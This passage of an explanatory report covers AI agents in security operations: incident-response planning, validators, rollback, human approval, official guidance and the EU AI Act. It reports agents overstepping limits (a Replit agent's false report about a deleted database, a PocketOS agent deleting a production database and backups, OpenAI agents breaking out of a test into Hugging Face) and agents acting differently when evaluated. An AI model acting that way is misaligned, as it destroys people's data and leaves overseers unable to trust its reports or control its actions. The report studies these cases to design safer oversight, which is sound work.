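3. Copy the disk as evidence.
4. Wipe it.
5. Upgrade the operating system.
6. Restore the data from a backup.

Across all the incidents, the method needed an average of 12.02 actions, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best model. That is 26% fewer actions, but recovery may not be 26% faster, because blocking an address takes seconds and rebuilding a server can take hours.

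The probability of a hallucinated action fell from 0.06 without abstention to 0.02 with it, a useful reduction but smaller than the 5% limit might suggest. If 60 of 1,000 choices were bad, and the method let through at most 5% of those and nearly all the good ones, only about 0.3% of executed actions would be bad. The observed rate may be higher because the method abstained from many good choices, let some bad ones through on a later attempt, or met incidents unlike its calibration cases. It requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary.

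There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison with other models. The datasets label events as harmless or malicious but contain no response plans, so the researchers wrote the correct plans themselves. They compared a small model that they had fine-tuned for incident response, DeepSeek-R1-14B, with general-purpose models from 2025. Newer models might do better without the method. In the tests, their model received written explanations of why an action was effective or ineffective, and the researchers don't report giving the other models the same help. These explanations are closer to the answer key that helped GPT-4 than to the feedback a digital twin would normally provide.

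Their earlier method, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), helps separate these effects because it never abstained and received no feedback on its actions. The same kind of small model also proposed three actions, simulated the rest of the recovery for each, and selected the one with the shortest recovery. It averaged 13.46 actions on the same four datasets, again compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

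The 2025 method already had most of its advantage over Gemini before the researchers added abstention and feedback, which reduced the average number of actions by about 11%. Without fine-tuning, the method needed an average of 25.68 actions, more than any of the general-purpose models. Abstention may be most valuable for preventing harmful actions, which a count of actions hardly measures.

Neither study tested an agent that acted alone on a working network. The 2025 paper recommends that its system's suggestions be "subject to human validation before execution in most cases", and the 2026 method's plan also goes to a security operator as advice.

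### Checks for vulnerabilities and patches

A validator is a check outside the model, such as a test or a working reproduction, that confirms or rejects the model's claim. Validators work best in software because a computer can run the program and observe the result. If an agent claims that a file crashes a PDF reader, the validator opens the file in an isolated copy of the reader. If the reader crashes, the flaw exists, even if the agent explained it poorly.

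But the check has to test the right thing. In the university penetration test, ARTEMIS reported a successful login that had not happened. To catch this error, a validator would have had to try opening a page that only logged-in users can see.

A patch needs more checks than a vulnerability because it has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working. The validator first runs the patched program on the file that caused the crash. It then runs the project's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken anything they cover. The validator can also use fuzzing to look for similar files that still cause a crash, and can compare how the original and patched programs handle the same ordinary files.

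Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent announced in October 2025 that finds and patches vulnerabilities, combines checks of this kind with a review by a separate critic model. The critic compares the original code with the modified code and looks for unintended changes. If it finds a problem, the agent revises the patch. When CodeMender was announced, human researchers still reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project.

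That human review was sensible, since patches that pass every automated check can still be wrong, as happened with Claude Code's patches after the AI Cyber Challenge. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. If the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. A second model can detect an unintended change that no test covers, but it is a weaker check than running the program because its answer is another prediction, and it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

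Suppose 40 of 100 patches are bad and the tests catch 30 of them. If a second model catches half of the remaining ten, five bad patches get through. If the second model tends to miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the patches, it might catch only one, and nine would get through. A SOC can estimate the second model's catch rate by giving it bad patches that have already passed the tests.

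### Why alerts seldom have such a check

A digital twin, or working copy of the network, helps an agent judge the consequences of an action more than the diagnosis behind it. The agent can use the twin to test whether isolating a server would interrupt a service, but not to find out whether an intruder is on the real server. If an alert reports a login from Singapore, even a perfect copy couldn't show who typed the password, because the login has already happened and can't be rerun. The agent may also miss some of the consequences if the twin is out of date, for instance because it lacks a service that the company added last week.

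Dismissing an alert is especially hard to validate because, as with the code alerts in the AI Cyber Challenge, finding no sign of an attack doesn't show that there was none. But a few alerts do have a good validator. To check whether an email attachment is malicious, the agent can open it on an isolated machine and watch what it does, although some malware stays inactive when it detects such a machine. For the Singapore login, the best validator may be the employee. The agent can arrange a call to the phone number in the staff directory rather than send an email, which a thief with the account could answer. Even a call may not be conclusive, since the employee might forget a VPN that switched on automatically.

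An agent can more often check parts of its investigation. An ordinary program can confirm that every log record cited in a report exists and contains the stated time, user and address. This doesn't catch omissions, but it does catch invented evidence, including the kind of false web address that the Companion, the agent in the university SOC, once produced.

An agent can also check empty search results, which led agents to dismiss many real attacks in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues. The agent knows that the employee logged in from Lisbon at 9:05, so before it concludes that the account did nothing after 9:50, it can run the same type of query for the period around 9:05. If the login doesn't appear, the query is faulty or the logs are incomplete, and the agent should not treat the empty result as evidence. If the login does appear, the query probably works, but the records after 9:50 could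 still be missing.

A sensible agent abstains more often when no validator exists. Whether the resulting reviews are worthwhile depends on the harm that errors and delays would cause, as discussed earlier.

### Undoing a wrong action

Some wrong actions will get past every check, so the agent also needs a way to undo them, called rollback. Before acting, the agent has to record the current state and work out the command that would reverse the change. For an account lock, the record would include the account's permissions and open sessions. The agent should read these from the system, because a model's memory of them could be wrong.

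After an agent acts, ordinary monitoring can detect some of the harm. If the agent isolates a server and the payment service stops responding, a separate program can reconnect the server. That program should run on a different machine from the agent, in case the agent has crashed or cut its own connection. It should also check that payments go through again.

Monitoring is less useful for other mistakes. If the agent locks an innocent employee's account, every system keeps running normally, and the SOC may not learn of the mistake until the employee calls. If the agent dismisses a real attack, there is no action to reverse. The SOC can reopen the alert, but the attacker keeps any data they copied in the meantime.

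Undoing an action can also be a mistake. Isolating a server disrupts service even when the server contains an intruder, and reconnecting it would give the intruder access again. A partial rollback can reduce this risk. For the Singapore login, the agent could unlock the account but end all open sessions and require a new password and an identity check. This would let an innocent employee return to work within minutes and keep out a thief who had only the old password.

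A rollback should reverse only the agent's own changes. Suppose the agent blocks a hostile address at 10:00 by adding a rule to the firewall, which controls what traffic may enter the network, and an engineer blocks a second hostile address at 10:10. Restoring the whole firewall configuration from before 10:00 would also remove the engineer's block, so the agent should delete only the rule it added. If the agent made several changes that depend on one another, it should normally undo them in reverse order.

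Some steps cannot be fully undone. In the ransomware example, the plan copies the server's disk before wiping it, so investigators can still examine the original contents if the wipe turns out to be a mistake. The copy is useful only if it is complete and readable, so the agent needs to test it before wiping the disk. The agent's own assurance that the copy is good is not enough, as the Replit agent's false claim about the deleted database showed.

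After a rollback, the agent still has the same logs, so it may repeat the action it just reversed. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, failing models often returned to an earlier draft word for word, and those that did were much less likely to succeed afterwards. Repeatedly isolating and reconnecting a server could do more damage than wrongly isolating it once. After one rollback, the SOC should block the agent from repeating the action until the agent has new evidence or an analyst has looked at the case.

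## Which decisions still need human approval?

No rollback can recover stolen data or undo an injury, so an organisation has to decide in advance which actions its agent may never take without human approval. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

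The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review every request to delete logs. In one of their scenarios, an agent that installs updates has broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission, and the company loses evidence it may need later.

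The agencies want an agent's designers or operators, not the agent itself, to decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that has misjudged an alert, or that an attacker has misled, may also misjudge how serious its response is. The agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't define "high-impact", so two security operations centers could both follow the advice and still disagree about whether locking the same account needs approval.

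The customer should be able to tighten the vendor's default limits on an agent. The vendor knows what the agent can do, but only the customer knows, for example, that an old machine labelled "test" now runs the payroll.

### Is any SOC work non-sensitive?

The advice, if taken literally, would keep agents out of most SOC work. To judge the Lisbon and Singapore logins, an agent has to read an employee's login history and perhaps their email. Security logs can contain credentials, as Hugging Face's did. Even looking up a suspicious address in an outside database sends data out of the network, which the agencies give as an example of an action that needs approval.

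The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in its July 2026 notice about OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test and into Hugging Face. The agency called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, keeping human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow.

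The two documents are consistent if agents can move beyond low-risk work after starting there. The May guidance supports this reading, because it also recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in phases. But neither document explains when a SOC may give agents sensitive work.

A SOC can assess the sensitivity of the data separately from the effect of the action. An agent with read-only access to email might still leak what it reads, and nobody can reverse a leak. The SOC can limit the agent to reading records connected to the alert and sending data to a short list of approved services. An ordinary program can check that each lookup sent to these services contains only the suspicious address. A person then approves the list once instead of approving every lookup.

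### When switching off is the dangerous choice

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical systems such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. Isolating a computer that runs a cooling pump may let a machine overheat, whereas isolating an infected laptop interrupts one person's work. A water company that cuts off its chlorine controller may stop an intruder but also send out untreated water. If a power company disconnects its control room, engineers may no longer see which lines are overloaded. Taking a hospital's records system offline could hide a patient's allergies from a doctor about to prescribe a drug.

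Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, advise in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025) that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments, because the models may be unreliable and can hallucinate. Safety here means physical safety. Companies that sell AI security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the guidance, so the caution doesn't come only from officials.

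The agencies place language models mainly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs where the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. An agent could then study signs of an intrusion without being able to move a valve, and an attacker who took over the agent would not gain a route to the machinery.

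Where AI controls equipment, the agencies want operators to limit what it can do without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, which works only if staff can still run the plant by hand. They suggest training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

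Testing is harder at a utility than in an office because a utility can't repeatedly switch off a working substation the way a SOC can isolate a spare laptop. The agencies recommend starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then using the live plant. Simulated controllers speed up testing when the physical effects don't need modelling, but those effects are often what a utility most needs to learn from a shutdown test.

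Some physical dangers develop too quickly for anyone to approve a response. Industrial plants already handle many of these with fixed safety systems, such as one that opens a valve when the pressure passes a set limit. These systems don't need a language model, and they should keep working if the agent fails or an attacker controls it.

### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". A stop button that froze an agent halfway through moving electricity from one line to another might not meet that condition. The system's maker must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

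Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A high-risk agent could therefore comply if a person watches it act and can stop it and reverse what it did.

Most SOC agents probably fall outside Article 14. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers safety components, the parts that protect people, property or the infrastructure itself from physical harm. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the act, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

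The European Commission's draft guidelines place one example system, which monitors an electricity grid's communication network for intruders, outside the high-risk class. But this system only alerts staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. The Commission does classify a system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns.

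Neither example settles the case of an agent that responds to an intrusion by disconnecting grid equipment. Its maker could describe it as a cybersecurity tool, and recital 55 would then seem to exclude it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, strengthens this argument because it makes a system's safety function depend on its provider's intended purpose.

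Other arguments favor including the agent. The amended definition, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines also treat controlling another safety system as a safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

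The EU AI Act's human oversight duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the class that includes critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. A hospital whose agent falls outside the act still has to decide who may disconnect the patient records system.

### Six actions, from reading logs to stopping a plant

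Sasha Slankamenac, the AI architect at Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent should have less authority when its actions are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what. The table applies his principle and the agencies' criteria to six actions. The entries are judgements about a typical organisation, and each SOC would need to adapt them to its own systems.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Reach | Evidence needed | Time available | Who decides |
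|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather logs | Nothing changes, but a leak is permanent | Records the agent may read | An alert | Seconds to minutes | Agent |
| Block a known malicious domain | Yes, in seconds | Anyone who needs that site | A match on a current, trusted list | Seconds to minutes | Agent, within limits people set |
| Isolate one laptop | Yes, in minutes, if reconnection works | Usually one employee | Known malware, or two independent signs of an intruder | Minutes | Agent, within limits; analyst reviews soon afterwards |
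| Lock an executive's account | The lock can, a missed deadline can't | The executive and everyone waiting for a decision | Suspicious login plus another sign, and a phone call if possible | Minutes | Analyst on duty |
| Isolate an identity server | Slowly, and perhaps only with emergency accounts | Everyone who logs in | Confirmed signs that an intruder controls the server | Minutes | Head of incident response with the server's owner |
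| Stop an industrial process | Restarting may take days, and injuries are permanent | Plant, customers and the public | Readings from instruments the intruder can't alter | Depends on the process | Plant operator with safety staff; agent has no access |

Blocking a domain, the name that identifies a website, is low-risk only if the whole domain is malicious. Attackers sometimes put harmful files on a popular file-sharing service, and blocking that service could stop thousands of people from working. A SOC can prevent this with a list of domains the agent may never block.

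Deciding whether to lock an executive's account is difficult because a thief could use it to approve a payment, but a wrongful lock could delay a merger. While the analyst considers a full lock, the agent could end the suspicious session and require a new identity check, as in the partial rollback described earlier.

An identity server checks who is allowed to log in to an organisation's other systems. Isolating it could lock out the security team along with the intruder, and reconnecting it might require a login that the server itself has to approve. The organisation therefore needs to have emergency accounts that work without the server and to test them before an attack.

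The same action can move down the table when an agent repeats it. For example, isolating one laptop affects one person, but isolating every laptop in a call centre shuts the centre down. The agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. A cap on how many laptops the agent can isolate is one such control.

As the Replit case showed, these limits have to be in the agent's permissions, not just in its instructions. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a similar case from May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

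### How can an agent earn more authority?

The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence gradually and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce it. A SOC could begin by letting the agent recommend actions but not carry them out. Once its recommendations have proved good enough, the agent could act with human approval, and later act alone on a narrow class of cases.

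VentureBeat suggests automating work where failure is recoverable, such as sorting reports of phishing emails, and then comparing the agent's decisions with people's decisions for 30 days. It also reports systems that agreed with experts more than 98% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence that the systems can detect attacks, because if one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an agent that called every alert harmless would agree with a perfect analyst 99.99% of the time.

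Thirty days may also be too short to measure missed attacks. At 10,000 alerts a day, the SOC would see 300,000 alerts, of which about 30 would be attacks. Even if the agent caught all 30, the SOC could be 95% confident only that the agent misses fewer than about one in ten attacks. Staging attacks would give the SOC more cases to test the agent on.

Frequent actions are easier to assess. Suppose the SOC will let the agent isolate laptops without approval once it is 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the isolations are mistakes. A trial of 149 recommendations with no mistakes would be enough, because an agent with a 2% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right (0.98¹⁴⁹). A trial that allowed one mistake would need 236 recommendations. If the agent recommends five isolations a day, the shorter trial would take about a month.

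An agent can't build up such a record for rare actions. If a company has to isolate its identity server once every five years, 149 real cases would take more than 700 years. Exercises on a copy of the server can show whether the agent follows the procedure, but not how well it recognises a real emergency. Human approval should therefore stay in place longest for actions that are both rare and very harmful, even if the agent performs perfectly on laptops.

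A good record can also mislead. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them. The record also applies only to the model and tools that were tested, so the SOC should repeat at least part of the trial when the vendor replaces the model. And attackers may target the agent only after the SOC has given it power worth exploiting.

### When should it lose authority?

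Suspending an agent after every mistake would make delegation pointless. An agent that isolates five laptops a day and is wrong 1% of the time will make a mistake about every 20 days, even though its error rate is half the 2% limit. The SOC should count these mistakes and reduce the agent's authority if the error rate exceeds 2%.

An agent that acts outside its limits should be suspended immediately. If it isolates a server when it has permission only for laptops, the controls have failed, and the agent's earlier accuracy no longer shows how much harm it could do. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent could otherwise restore the access it had just lost.

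In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents in which AI agents depart from their instructions. The agencies want organisations to assess the risks, and leadership to be satisfied, before an agent's work starts or resumes. The practices also cover near misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says are defined as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. They are mainly for organisations that train and test agents, but can also apply to those that deploy them.

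One definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection, because those actions count as instructed. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a security operations center should suspend the agent in either case, because wrongly isolating a payment server does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused it.

The SOC also needs enough analysts to take over when it suspends the agent's authority. If this happens during an attack and nobody is ready, the suspension may help the attacker. One solution is to withdraw only the agent's power to act, so that it can still gather evidence for the analysts.

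### Should people approve every consequential action?

The six agencies favour human approval for every high-impact action. VentureBeat's "bounded autonomy" similarly has agents handle triage and people approve containment in severe cases. The best argument for requiring approval is that some mistakes are too harmful for an organisation to learn by trial and error.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the risks to people grow as they give an agent more control. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

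This example supports human approval when people have independent evidence to check. It gives less support to approval by an analyst who sees only the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues also use "fully autonomous agent" to mean one that can write and run its own code without human constraints, so their argument doesn't rule out an agent that can isolate ten laptops an hour and do nothing else.

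The research firm Gartner has argued that there will never be a fully autonomous SOC. One concern is that teams that depend on automation lose the skills to investigate for themselves. VentureBeat cites another Gartner forecast, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, mainly because of unclear business value and inadequate governance. That forecast covers all kinds of business and doesn't show that SOC agents make bad decisions. Gartner's argument is also compatible with letting an agent act alone on routine alerts.

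When people approve every consequential action, it is fair to hold an analyst accountable for approving a wrong one only if the analyst had the evidence, time and authority to refuse it. Without all three, the approval step mainly provides someone to blame. A manager who gives analysts 17 seconds per request is accountable for much of what they miss.

### Can people approve actions in advance?

Slankamenac prefers that people use their judgement on policies, thresholds and the decisions "that carry real weight". In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, similarly wants agents to speed up triage and response while people oversee critical decisions.

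CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 2026) gives this position some official support. CISA advises organisations to designate authorised users for "preapproved and tested containment actions", so it accepts that an organisation can decide which actions are acceptable before an attack starts. But the advice refers to people, so it doesn't endorse agents that act alone.

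The best argument for approving actions in advance is that the right people have time to take part. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Whether to interrupt a payment service depends on what the finance department, the customers and the managers can tolerate. A company can consult them all months before an incident, which an analyst can't do at three in the morning.

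Advance permissions become dangerous when nobody reviews them. The six agencies describe a company that gave a purchasing agent broad permissions and checked them only at deployment. Other agents came to trust it, and an attacker who compromised one of its tools could change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. A SOC can reduce this risk by making each permission expire after a set period, such as three months, unless its owner renews it.

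If an agent causes harm while acting within its limits, the people who set those limits are accountable. In Slankamenac's division of work, leaders decide which business processes must keep running, and security specialists turn those decisions into controls. If the agent exceeds its limits, accountability depends on whether the specialists configured the controls badly or the vendor supplied controls that didn't work.

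### How far could near-full autonomy go?

Velisaris of IBM and Endika Gil-Uriarte of Alias Robotics want agents to handle most of the defence. Their main argument is speed, but the evidence about supervisors supports a stronger one. If an agent makes fewer serious mistakes alone than it does with the tired or busy people who would actually review its work, requiring their approval makes the organisation less safe.

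This argument is convincing for actions that an agent takes often and has a measured record on. It is much weaker for actions that affect an identity server or a power station, where the agent has no comparable record and a single error could be disastrous. Even the airliner in Velisaris's comparison has pilots on board.

Another way to deal with slow approval is to reduce the number of emergency decisions. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline may take an hour. He recommends removing services, old credentials and outside connections that the business doesn't need.

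When an agent has near-full autonomy, no individual makes the decision that causes harm. The leaders who deployed the agent and accepted its risks are therefore accountable, and the vendor may share legal liability, depending on the contract and local law. The six agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. Organisations should do this before the agent takes its first action.

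The cause of a wrongful account lock can still be difficult to trace if one agent gathers the evidence, another judges it and a third locks the account, because each may have acted reasonably given what it received. The agencies recommend keeping a unified record of the exchanges between agents and preventing the agents from altering the logs. Without that record, the leaders would still be accountable for the wrongful lock but might not know what to fix.
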